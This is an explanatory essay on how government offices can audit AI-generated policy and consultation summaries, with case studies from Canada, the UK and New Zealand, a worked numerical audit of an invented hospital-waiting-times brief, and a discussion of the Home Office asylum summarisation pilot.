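Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows the same pattern in tests of AI agents, where detecting a 2-point gap took about 9 runs and a 1-point gap took 36. Ten summaries per version are enough to catch a large difference in one important brief. A bias as slight as Gemma's shows up only across hundreds of documents, so an office looking for one should use its runs on many different documents and compare the two versions of each. Even a thousand summaries of the flood report would reveal very little about how the next report would be summarised.

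### Whose framing it is

It is fair to object that every summary frames its source, because nobody can cut 140 pages to one without choosing what the problem is. Entman observed that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame. No official has ever written an unframed brief, so it would be unreasonable for a department to demand one.

The objection is right about the goal, but it doesn't invalidate the swap test, which doesn't require a neutral summary. The test requires only that the same statement get the same treatment whoever makes it, so it can't detect framing that a model applies to everyone. For example, a model that turned all safety problems into questions of cost would pass every swap of party or gender.

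To catch a change in framing, the auditor has to compare the brief with the source, using Entman's four functions, and then decide whether the change was justified. Keeping the source's framing is sometimes wrong. For example, a summary of a phone company's submission that adopts the company's view of the problem passes on the company's lobbying. Changing the framing can also help the reader, such as when the minister asked about safety and the report was mainly about procurement.

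It matters more that the reader can tell where the framing came from. A minister who has worked with the same official for two years knows, for example, that the official worries about budgets, and can allow for that or ask about it. A model's framing may come from the source, the office's prompt or the model's training, and the reader can't tell which from the text alone. The office can at least attach the prompt and state at the top of the brief which question the brief answers.

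The summary can also include a rival interpretation. Entman distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a text and making a second interpretation as easy to notice as the first. A line about power cuts at the end of a page on savings is a scattered fact. The summary could give the minister both interpretations in about thirty words by opening with two sentences, one saying that phone alerts would cost a third less and the other that people in two valleys may get no warning in a storm.

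## Briefs that condense thousands of submissions

A public consultation produces thousands of separate submissions, with no executive summary and no agreed description of the problem. The brief is often the first text that treats them as a whole, so its writer, whether a person or a model, has to decide how much emphasis each opinion gets. An auditor then has no original framing to compare with the brief's, as there would be if the brief summarised a single hearing report.

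### Numbers, people and arguments

A point in a consultation can deserve emphasis because many people made it, because of who made it, or because the argument for it is strong. Suppose that the government in the flood example also asks the public about replacing the sirens, and 5,000 people and organisations reply:

| Point | Replies | Who made it | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know and trust the sirens | 3,100, including 2,600 copies of one letter | Residents across the region | Personal preference |
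| Phone alerts would cost less | 900 | Mostly people outside the valleys | The government's own estimate |
| Deaf residents rely on the sirens' flashing lights | 40 | Deaf residents and a charity | Direct experience |
| The phone masts lose power in storms | 2 | The engineer and the network operator | Records of past power cuts |

A brief that ranks points by how many submissions raise them will list trust in the sirens first and probably leave out the masts. Ranking by who stands to lose most might put the deaf residents first, and ranking by evidence would put the masts first. It is better not to combine these criteria into a single weight. If the reference list has separate columns for number, source and argument, a reader can see why each point was included.

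The numbers also cover only the people who chose to reply. In RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025), Xinyu Fu, a planning researcher at the University of Waikato, says that developers write many of the submissions on local plans in New Zealand. A count can therefore show how common a view is among the replies, but not among the public.

### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

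In October 2025, Canada's innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), over 11,300 respondents gave more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions under eight headings, such as commercialisation, security, and safe AI and public trust. Separately, 28 appointed experts wrote 32 reports.

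The ministry analysed the answers with survey software and a "classification pipeline", in which four language models (GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and Cohere's Command A) cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, and the ministry reported a success rate of at least 90% in sorting the answers. It analysed the expert reports in the same way. Officials then drafted a public summary from the pipeline's output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others. They released it in February 2026 and said traditional methods would have taken months longer.

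The summary says that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for talent, that concerns about premature deployment were "widespread", and that "many" were strongly sceptical of generative AI. It gives no count for any theme, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means 500 people or 5,000.

The ministry did count respondents' backgrounds. In the full report, 35% of the 1,860 people who named their sector worked in IT. The accompanying web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, gives the 35% figure but omits the fact that about five in six respondents named no sector.

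The 90% success rate applies to the sorting of answers, not to the text of the summary. At that rate, about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers could be misplaced. If the errors were spread evenly, the ranking of the largest themes would hardly change. But a theme raised in 3% of the answers appears in only about 1,900 of them, so the models could misplace every one of those and the success rate could still be 90%.

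### A keyword count and a second reading

In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers. It drew up keyword lists for several themes and searched the published answers for those words.

| Theme | Entries containing a keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic benefits | 35.6% |
| Harms, overall | 34.6% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
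| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

BetaKit concluded that Canadians were as concerned about AI's harms as excited about its economic benefits, and that productivity might matter less to them than the ministry's summary suggested.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because a keyword count measures mentions, not views. Someone who writes that privacy fears are exaggerated still adds to the count for ethical harms. Respondents also tend to repeat the words of the question. Of the ten word families that BetaKit found most often, seven (ethics, sector, industry, investment, risk, environment and talent) appear in the ministry's questions. One question asked about the "business enabling environment", so an answer that repeated the phrase may have counted as a mention of environmental harm. BetaKit's article gives only examples of its keywords, so this is hard to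 rule out.

The summary follows the order of the questionnaire, so the fact that AI adoption comes second doesn't reflect the respondents' priorities or any emphasis from the models. This weakens the point about productivity, which rests partly on that order. BetaKit's simpler complaint is stronger, because the pipeline had already sorted the answers into themes and the ministry could have published a count for each.

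BetaKit asked the minister's office how the ministry had weighted the responses. A spokesperson did not explain the weighting, but pointed to the public summary and the full data file and said the government was continuing to strengthen its engagement with underrepresented groups. The summary includes a caveat that it is "not relaying a granular view" of the consultation. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that such reports are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was" and of the policy direction.

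That defence is reasonable if the officials who write the strategy work from the detailed data. It is weaker if a minister reads only the summary, because a flavour of the submissions doesn't show which of two conflicting demands had more support.

The expert reports are few enough to read, so the ministry's summary of them can be checked more closely. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist describes uploading all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asking for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He found that the ministry had consistently softened the experts' advice. The experts argued that Canada was weak at turning research into products, and some blamed slow procurement and funding decisions. Some thought that grants had shielded firms from the market. Some wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put domestic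 firms at a disadvantage. The ministry's account of the reports mentions "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation, but no disagreement.

Geist's evidence also comes from AI summaries, which is an obvious weakness. Geist asked for disagreements, while the ministry built its pipeline to find common themes, so their summaries of the same documents could differ even if nobody softened the content.

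A human reader's findings offer some support. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry, looked through some of the reports and found that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. The ministry could also have had people read all the experts' reports. Pixel Envy's *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy* notes that they run to 348 pages and that BetaKit assigned a reporter to review them all.

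### Separating the models' share from the officials'

Even if the summary hides disagreements, the models may not be responsible. Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, points out that people put a spin on summaries all the time. Scassa also found a shift within the document that anyone can check without AI. The main text mentions calls for "meaningful regulation" and, for generative AI, "strict regulation" with penalties. The conclusion refers mostly to regulatory clarity, certification standards and audits, which Scassa called a convenient consensus around where the government was probably heading. (The conclusion does keep one of the stronger demands, for strict liability laws.)

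BetaKit likewise noticed that the takeaways echoed much of what the minister and the prime minister had advocated before the consultation. Officials may have steered the text, but a questionnaire built around the government's priorities could have had the same effect, and so could a model that tends to write blandly. Four kinds of record would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Record | What it could show |
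|---|---|
| The prompts and every version of the list of themes | Whether anyone asked the models to look for disagreement |
| The pipeline's raw output, with counts | Whether the models had already lost the disputes |
| The log of human review | Which themes staff merged, renamed or removed |
| Successive drafts with changes marked | Whether officials softened the wording, and at what stage |

If the dispute over regulation is missing from the raw output, the models or their instructions caused the omission. If it is in the output but not in the first draft, the drafters left it out. If it disappears from a later draft, somebody removed it during editing or approval.

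Blair Attard-Frost writes in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED has not disclosed the prompts, the classification criteria, the review procedures or which passages the models wrote. ISED did publish the public's answers and the expert reports, and Scassa says this openness made the criticism possible. Anyone could therefore run the same models on the expert reports with a neutral prompt. If every draft mentioned the dispute over regulation, that would point to the ministry's prompts or editing.

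Such records sometimes become public. In New Zealand, someone used the Official Information Act to ask the business ministry, MBIE, for the prompt and response behind a summary of consultation feedback. The ministry supplied documentation, confirmed that it had used Copilot, and said it had checked the results against the raw data.

Canada has since published its strategy, *AI for All*. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) identifies 20 policies in it and nine challenges, including public trust and unequal access. That list can't show how much the summary influenced any of them.

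### How accurate the official tools are

Britain has tested its consultation software more openly. I.AI, the team behind the original Redbox, built Consult, a tool that looks for themes in the answers to each question. Officials edit and approve the list of themes, and a language model then assigns each answer to one or more of them. Consult can therefore count how many answers fall under each theme, which the Canadian summary does not do. Officials write the report.

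The table gives F1 scores for three consultations. Here, F1 measures how closely two sets of themes match, and 1 is a perfect score. The sources are Makinson, Lowe and colleagues' *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Scottish consultation, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* for the water review, and the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for disability benefits.

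| Consultation | Size | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers and each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures in Scotland | About 2,000 responses | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers reviewed | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Consult performed well. It sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check them. On disability benefits, reviewers changed nothing in 73% of answers, and their corrections to the rest moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the ranking. Consult performed no worse on answers from people who reported a disability.

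However, the design of the disability test favours Consult. The reviewers saw its themes first and then corrected them, so they may have accepted plausible suggestions that they would not have made themselves. The median answer took 19 seconds to review. Starting both reviewers from Consult's themes can also make Consult look closer to them than they are to each other. For example, suppose two reviewers each leave the themes unchanged in 80% of answers, independently of each other, and never make the same correction. Consult matches each reviewer 80% of the time, but the reviewers match each other only when neither makes a change, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Real reviewers sometimes make the same correction, which narrows the gap.

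The government also announced that, on the water responses, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison is uneven too, because Consult had two chances to match.

Small changes in ranking can matter to a brief. Makinson and colleagues describe the effect on the Scottish rankings as negligible. On one question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B had 329 and A had 250. The themes only swapped places, but a brief based on the uncorrected figures would have had the wrong main concern.

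Consult is weakest on points that are missing from its list. In the Scottish test it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had treated an unlisted reason as no reason. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a way of marking negative comments. But the reviewers later realised that most of the missing points had been on a longer list that Consult produced and then condensed. As in the second step of hierarchical summarisation, Consult could not restore the dropped points when it sorted the responses.

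On disability benefits, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers. I.AI reasonably took this as reassurance that the list had not missed any common theme, but 4.5% is about 3,200 answers. The ranking test also excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. If Consult had misplaced the two replies about phone masts, neither result would have shown it. Reviewers added almost three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult missed points more often than it invented them.

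These limits will matter more as people check less. The UK government has announced that departments will use Consult on major consultations without reading every response, although officials will still review the themes and how Consult sorts the answers.

A tool from the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute extracts rare points separately from the main themes, under the name "golden insights", according to Highways Magazine. It uses several models and assigns an answer to a theme only if most of them agree. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the tool was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. The department relies partly on people to review the list of themes, but reviewing the list won't correct an answer that the models have put under the wrong theme.

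Another way to check summaries is to ask the respondents. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes PlanAI, which summarised three English planning consultations in 16 minutes, a task that had taken staff 18.5 hours. A related tool summarises each comment as a person submits it and lets them amend the summary. The respondent is the best person to spot a missing point, but can't see whether it later appears in the overall summary.

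The New Zealand cases are more useful for their designs than for their accuracy figures. The Ministry for Regulation received 22,821 submissions on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill. RNZ reports that a language model classified each one as supporting, partly supporting, opposing or unclear, while staff read a sample of 939 to identify themes and looked at another 605 separately. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) confirmed that the minister received the resulting summary in March 2025.

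This division of labour makes sense, because a position is easier to classify than an argument. But rare arguments can easily fall outside the sample. If the 939 were a random sample, a point made by 23 people would have a 38% chance of being left out.

The Ministry of Transport (2024) had both staff and Copilot analyse submissions on speed limits. It also ran Copilot on an older consultation that staff had already reported on. This second comparison is a cleaner test than the test of Consult, because Copilot's answers could not have influenced the staff.

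### Whether minority views survive

Tools that sort submissions by theme at least give a count for small themes. When a model summarises opinions directly, it may leave out a minority view entirely, as summaries of European Parliament debates did with some speakers.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of AI summaries of opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, summarised the opinions in batches. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymaking. The researchers trained a small model to predict such ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. They found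 that the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions and that the order of the opinions also affected the results.

The scoring model is only a rough guide. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model. A short summary that gave every view space in proportion to its support would still describe a minority opinion less fully than a majority one, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that the minority received less than its share. For a brief, it matters more whether a view held by 5% of respondents gets one line or none.

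One remedy, cited in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), is to prompt models to extract how often each opinion occurs before writing the summary. The counts won't ensure that a rare view gets into the brief, but an auditor can check them and see which opinions the summary left out.

ISED made some effort to find minority opinions in the Canadian answers. Outside researchers suggested using the expert reports to refine the search for "meaningful" ones. That may have helped the models identify informed points that few people raised. It could also have favoured minority views that the appointed experts shared, although a consultation is partly meant to gather views from other people.

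### Campaigns and tailored submissions

Organised campaigns can raise the count for a theme. In the flood example, 2,600 copies of one letter raise the count for trust in the sirens from 500 separate replies to 3,100. The letters are legitimate, since 2,600 people chose to send them, but a reader should know that they all contain the same argument. Campaigns may be a response to how governments consult. Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer, told RNZ that people send simple messages of support or opposition in bulk when they get only one real chance to comment.

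Software can easily group identical letters, but letters that make the same point in different words are harder to group, and anyone with a language model can now produce them in large numbers. An office that counts each letter as an independent reply will overstate how many people thought of the point themselves.

Consult's main results don't show whether someone could word a submission so that a model gave it extra prominence, because they measure agreement with reviewers, not resistance to manipulation. There is evidence, which Fu also mentions, that models respond to order and to the wording of prompts. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure the risk. Shuffling the submissions and summarising them again is easy, and a point that is prominent in only one version deserves a closer look.

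### Checking a consultation summary

The most useful addition to a consultation summary is a count beside every theme. It should cover respondents rather than answers, since someone who answers 26 questions could otherwise be counted 26 times, and it should show campaign letters separately. Words such as "many" and "widespread" can stay if the number follows them.

To check the counts, people who haven't seen the model's themes should sort a random sample of submissions by hand. The auditor should then compare their results with the model's theme by theme, because an overall success rate can hide a theme that the model nearly always misses. The sample needs to be larger if the office wants to check rarer themes.

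The sample will not reliably include points that almost nobody raised. A random sample of 200 of the 5,000 flood replies has only about an 8% chance of including either of the two about the masts. The water review's team partly addressed this problem by reading the responses from stakeholders in full as well as using Consult. Doing the same in the flood consultation would have brought up the network operator's reply.

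Finally, the office should publish the themes that it found but left out of the brief, with a reason for each:

| Theme | Separate replies | Campaign letters | In the brief? | Reason for omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the sirens | 500 | 2,600 | Yes | |
| Lower cost of alerts | 900 | 0 | Yes | |
| Flashing lights for deaf residents | 40 | 0 | Yes | |
| Siren tests frighten pets | 65 | 0 | No | Would not affect the decision |
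| Masts lose power in storms | 2 | 0 | No | Technical detail |

An official can write down the last reason in a few seconds, and the minister or anyone in the two valleys can then challenge it.

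## A full audit of one brief, worked through with numbers

In this invented case, a parliamentary committee publishes a 60-page inquiry into hospital waiting times. The committee studied nine hospitals that tried sending patients home earlier after surgery to free beds for people still waiting. The health minister has to decide whether to extend the scheme to every hospital, and a language model has condensed the inquiry into one page. An auditor has to judge whether the minister can safely base the decision on that page.

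The auditor should not be the official who prompted the model. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), British guidance on checking government analysis, requires the analyst and the checker to be different people, even for quick and simple work. A one-page summary is simpler than the models and forecasts the guidance mostly covers, but the person who produces it is just as likely to overlook their own omissions.

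### The panel's list

Before anyone opens the brief, three officials read the inquiry and agree on a ranked list of ten findings. Each finding has a weight from 1 (background) to 5 (could reverse the decision on its own).

| Finding | Weight | Page | Place in the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Average waits fell from 19 weeks to 14 during the trial | 5 | 9 | 2nd |
| B. Four of the nine hospitals restarted the clock when they postponed an operation, so real waits were longer than the records show | 5 | 31 | Absent |
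| C. 18% waited too long | 4 | 4 | 1st |
| D. Early discharge may raise readmissions in two of nine hospitals | 4 | 54 | 6th |
| E. Extending the scheme would cost £40 million a year | 3 | 16 | 3rd |
| F. Some areas have too few community nurses to look after patients at home | 3 | 26 | Absent |
| G. Text reminders cut missed appointments | 2 | 21 | 4th |
| H. The hospitals use incompatible booking software | 2 | 36 | Absent |
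| I. Most staff liked the scheme | 1 | 42 | 5th |
| J. Hospital websites explain waiting times badly | 1 | 47 | Absent |

For comparison, suppose a second brief of the same length contains findings A to F, in the panel's order and with the inquiry's wording. No other six findings have a higher total weight.

### Coverage

Both briefs contain six of the ten findings, so their plain coverage is 0.60. To get weighted coverage, the auditor adds up the weights of the findings in each brief and divides by 30, the total for all ten:

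$$\text{model's brief (C, A, E, G, I, D)} = \frac{4+5+3+2+1+4}{30} = \frac{19}{30} \approx 0.63$$

$$\text{comparison brief (A to F)} = \frac{5+5+4+4+3+3}{30} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80$$

The whole difference comes from the comparison brief including B and F (combined weight 8), while the model's brief includes G and I instead (combined weight 3).

Both briefs also score six out of six for faithfulness if the checker only asks whether each statement has a source passage in the inquiry. That is generous to the model's brief, which turned the cautious finding D into a firm one. A strict checker would mark D as unsupported and lower the brief's faithfulness score to 5/6. If D also earned only half its weight for coverage, the brief's coverage score would drop from 0.63 to 0.57 (17/30).

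The score can't show which findings are missing. A brief with A, B, D, F, I and J would also contain six findings and score 19/30, but it would include both findings that could reverse the decision.

B matters more than its weight suggests, because it affects how the minister should read A. If the four hospitals restarted the clock more often during the trial than before it, some of the fall from 19 weeks to 14 came from the restarts rather than from shorter waits. Weighted coverage scores each finding separately, so the model's brief gets full credit for A even though it leaves out the reason to doubt it.

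### Order

Six findings make 15 pairs. To calculate the rank correlation, the auditor notes, for each finding in the brief, which later findings the panel ranked higher.

| In the brief's order | Panel's rank | Later findings that the panel ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | A |
| A | 1 | None |
| E | 5 | D |
| G | 7 | D |
| I | 9 | D |
| D | 4 | None |

Four pairs are in the wrong order and the other 11 are in the right one:

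$$\tau = \frac{11 - 4}{15} = \frac{7}{15} \approx 0.47$$

The comparison brief scores 1. A score of 0.47 is hard to interpret on its own, since six findings in random order would do at least as well about 14% of the time. The table is more useful because it shows that D is involved in three of the four wrong pairs, having fallen from fourth place in the panel's list to last in the brief. Moving D up to third place would raise $\tau$ to 13/15, or 0.87.

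The brief's findings come from pages 4, 9, 16, 21, 42 and 54 of the inquiry, so the model kept them in the inquiry's order. A random ordering of the six would match the page order only once in 720 times. D probably fell to last place because the inquiry covers readmissions near the end, not because the model rated it unimportant. The brief also contains nothing from between pages 21 and 42, where the inquiry discusses B, F and H.

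### Wording and framing

The inquiry's finding that early discharge "may raise readmissions in two of nine hospitals" became "raises readmissions" in the brief. The change saved six words but removed both the doubt and the fact that the problem concerned only two hospitals. A minister who believed the brief might reject the scheme for all nine, when closer monitoring of those two would have been enough.

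The brief also changed "18% waited too long" to "82% were seen in time". The two figures are equivalent, but readers may react to them differently. *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction* (Olsen, 2015) reports two experiments on a large, representative sample of Danes. People judged hospital services more negatively when they saw a dissatisfaction rate, such as 10% dissatisfied, instead of the equivalent satisfaction rate, 90% satisfied. The effect was weaker among people who had worked at a hospital, but a health minister may not have that experience. The simplest correction is to give both figures.

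Omitting B, rewording C and putting D last make the scheme look better, but the firmer wording of D makes it look worse. This mixture is weak evidence against a deliberate slant, and it means the auditor can't correct the brief by mentally adjusting it in one direction.

### Finding the cause

To find out why B is missing, the auditor generates ten new summaries with the original prompt and length limit. Five are based on the inquiry as published, and none of them includes B. For the other five, the auditor moves B's chapter to the front, and four of them include B.

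The model usually included B when it came early, which suggests that it left B out partly because of where B comes in the inquiry. Without moving the chapter, the auditor couldn't have separated the effect of B's position from the effect of its being mentioned in only one chapter. Late position and few mentions often go together. *Gavel* (2026), a test of summaries of long legal cases, found that items few cases contain also come up less often within a case, usually near the end. Settlement terms, for example, were found in only 8 of 100 cases.

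But ten runs are too few to prove much. If position made no difference, a gap as large as the one between zero out of five and four out of five would still occur by chance about 5% of the time. If B had appeared in three of the five summaries instead of four, that figure would be 17%, so the strength of the result depends on a single summary.

The usual formula for a margin of error hides this weakness. It gives a range of $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of runs. With none out of five, the margin is zero, as if B could never appear in the original order. With four out of five, the range runs from 45% to an impossible 115%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends methods that suit small samples. The table uses one of these, the exact binomial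 interval. The bottom row shows what the intervals would be for the same shares with ten times as many runs.

| Summaries of each version | B's likely rate, original order | B's likely rate, chapter first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (B in 0 and in 4) | 0–52% | 28–99% |
| 50 (B in 0 and in 40) | 0–7% | 66–90% |

*Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) settled on 50 runs for a different task, using a model to score images of lecture boards. It scored one image 5,000 times and found that average scores were stable from about 50 runs. The number needed for a summary depends on how much the summaries vary, which can be a lot. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) had three models write 100 summaries of each document with a fixed prompt. For one news article, the summaries' similarity to a human-written one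 ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is the maximum. Adding runs can widen the gap between the best and worst summaries but never narrow it, so five runs will usually make a model look steadier than it is. All three models had about four billion parameters or fewer, and a department's model may be more consistent.

Even 50 runs would cover only this inquiry, whereas Li and colleagues define position bias by a model's average performance over a collection of inputs. Published results on such collections differ. Ma found a slight lean towards the first article, but *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found no significant effect of position when 13 openly available models summarised sets of news articles in four different orders. The sets contained fewer than 5,000 words, and the study measured overall quality and political fairness, so an important finding could have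 appeared in some summaries and not others without much effect on the scores.

Moving a chapter to the front may also make it look like the main subject of the inquiry. The auditor can test this by moving H's chapter there instead. If H then appears in most summaries, the summaries probably favour whatever comes first, including findings the panel thought minor.

Fortunately, the minister doesn't need an answer to any of this. B belongs in the brief whatever the reason for its absence.

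### The note to the minister

Government auditors set out a finding in a standard form. Graduate School USA's introductory lesson, *Audit Findings*, lists its parts as the criteria (what should be the case), the condition (what is the case), the effect, the cause and a recommendation. A minister mainly needs the condition, the effect and the recommendation, so the note can start with the recommendation and cover the cause in a line.

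Pages 31 to 34 of the inquiry are worth reading before deciding on early discharge (they take about ten minutes), because the one-page brief omits their finding that four of the nine hospitals restarted the clock when they postponed an operation. Patients therefore waited longer than the records show, and the fall in average waits from 19 weeks to 14 may be smaller than it looks. The brief's "raises readmissions" should be "may raise readmissions in two of nine hospitals" (page 54), and this is the main risk to patients, though the brief mentions it last. Its "82% were seen in time" should add "and 18% waited too long" (page 4), though both figures come from the same unreliable records. The brief also omits a shortage of community nurses in some areas, which could delay the scheme there (page 26). Three officials ranked the inquiry's ten main findings before seeing the brief, which contains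 six of them, carrying 63% of the total weight. The model may have missed the point about the clock because it comes halfway through the inquiry, but ten test runs are too few to be sure. Nobody has checked the inquiry's own figures against hospital records.

The last two sentences follow the Government Analysis Function's advice to include known limits in a statement about checking. The note leaves out the rank correlation, because 0.47 would be no more useful to the minister than "the brief mentions it last".

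### Restore, rewrite or read the chapter

The note includes requests for three kinds of repair. Restoring a finding is enough when one sentence can convey it and it doesn't change the meaning of the rest of the brief, as with the shortage of nurses. C and D need rewriting because their wording in the brief is misleading. The minister should read the chapter when a missing finding changes the meaning of others. A sentence about the clock would warn the minister that 14 weeks is too low, but the chapter may show how much too low it is, or whether the hospitals also restarted the clock before the trial.

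An official can make the first two kinds of repair by hand in a few minutes. To make room, they can cut G and I, which leaves A to F and raises weighted coverage to 0.80. Asking the model for a new brief is riskier because the model may also change correct sentences, so the auditor would have to check the whole page again.

If so much is missing that the office needs a new draft, it can give the model the panel's list. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) includes a prompt of this kind for government reports. It asks for a one-page summary that focuses only on the key points, which are numbered at the end of the prompt. For a brief, "include at least these points" is safer, since the panel may have missed something too.

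The model could also extract the findings from the inquiry one chapter at a time before anyone writes a summary. In the legal test, working through the documents in chunks recovered 28.2 percentage points more of the checklist items than the summaries of the five best commercial models contained on average. Some of that gain probably came from not having to fit everything into a summary, so the result better supports using the method to collect findings than to write the page.

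### How long it takes, and what to drop

The times below are rough estimates for the invented inquiry. The panel's time is based on reading about 24,000 words at 240 words a minute, plus 20 minutes for the ranking.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Three officials read the inquiry and rank its findings | 6 hours in total |
| Look for the ten findings in the brief | 15 minutes |
| Calculate coverage and rank correlation | 5 minutes |
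| Compare the wording with the inquiry | 15 minutes |
| Check the framing | 10 minutes |
| Generate ten summaries and look for B | 20 minutes |
| Write the note | 15 minutes |

The estimate of 15 minutes for ten findings comes from another kind of checking. *AgentHop* (2026) reports how long seven people took to review questions and answers about scientific papers, using a sheet that a model had prepared for each item. The median review took 88 seconds, or about 15 minutes for ten. The slowest reviewer had a median of 211 seconds, or about 35 minutes for ten. Only one person reviewed each item, so the times don't show whether faster reviewers were as accurate.

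The panel accounts for more than four fifths of the total. When an office can't spare three people for two hours, one person can make a shorter list from the questions behind the decision, but without the protection of a second opinion.

The auditor can drop the ten extra summaries first, because the repair is the same whatever they show. The auditor can drop the rank correlation next, because looking at where the top findings appear in the brief takes a few seconds and is more informative.

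After that, it is better to check fewer findings than to check all of them less carefully. Lin and colleagues' detector for omissions in hospital summaries offers the same choice by letting the user set how many source sentences to examine. Examining fewer saves reviewing time but misses more omissions. In the invented inquiry, findings A to D carry 18 of the 30 points of weight. Looking for those four would take about six minutes, and comparing their wording perhaps ten more. The auditor would discover that B was missing, that C had new framing, and that D was stated too firmly and placed too low, and would miss only the shortage of nurses. In a real brief, the worst fault could be in a finding that the panel ranked seventh, which this shorter check would miss.

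An auditor with time for only one check should look for omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI-written medical notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Policy briefs may have a different mix of errors, but a minister is also much less likely to notice a missing finding than an odd sentence.

The auditor should list in the note anything the audit leaves out. British guidance recommends tackling the greatest risks first when time is short, then telling the person who asked for the work which risks remain. For the shortened audit, one line would do: "Nobody has checked the brief for findings E to J." If nobody has time to check even A to D, the auditor should tell the minister in the note that the brief is unchecked, so the minister can judge whether the decision can wait a day.

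## Running checks across an institution

The audit of the hospital brief took more than seven hours of staff time. An office that produces thousands of summaries a month can't spend that long on each one, so it has to check a sample and rely on standing rules for the rest. The best-documented example is the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which uses a language model to summarise interviews with people claiming asylum.

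In the asylum interview, a claimant explains what they fled and what they fear would happen if they returned. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it for the caseworker who decides the claim. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summarising tool. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first trial and 45 in the second, and each time a comparison group of 15 worked without them. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. Those with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

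Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The remaining summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot tool simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the references were missing. Of the 26 people who answered a survey after the first trial, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

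To see whether the tool affected decisions, staff reviewed a sample from each group using the department's usual quality scores. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the summaries had neither improved nor harmed decisions.

### Why the pilot could have missed an effect

The specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause a bad decision, so the pilot tested what happens when caseworkers receive screened summaries. It provides little evidence about what happens when faulty summaries reach them.

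The numbers were also small. The Home Office did not publish how many decisions it reviewed, but suppose that it reviewed all 429 and that about half were satisfactory. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{334} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{95}} \approx 0.058.$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a study needs that difference to be at least about 2.8 times the standard error, or 16 percentage points in the pilot. The pilot would more likely than not have missed a ten-point drop, and it would have been even less sensitive if it had reviewed fewer decisions.

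The quality scores may not be reliable either. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports on Calibre, the system that holds them. Inspectors calculated from its records that 54% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's analysis gave 62% for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. These figures are from after the pilot, but the gap is large compared with the effects such a pilot needs to detect.

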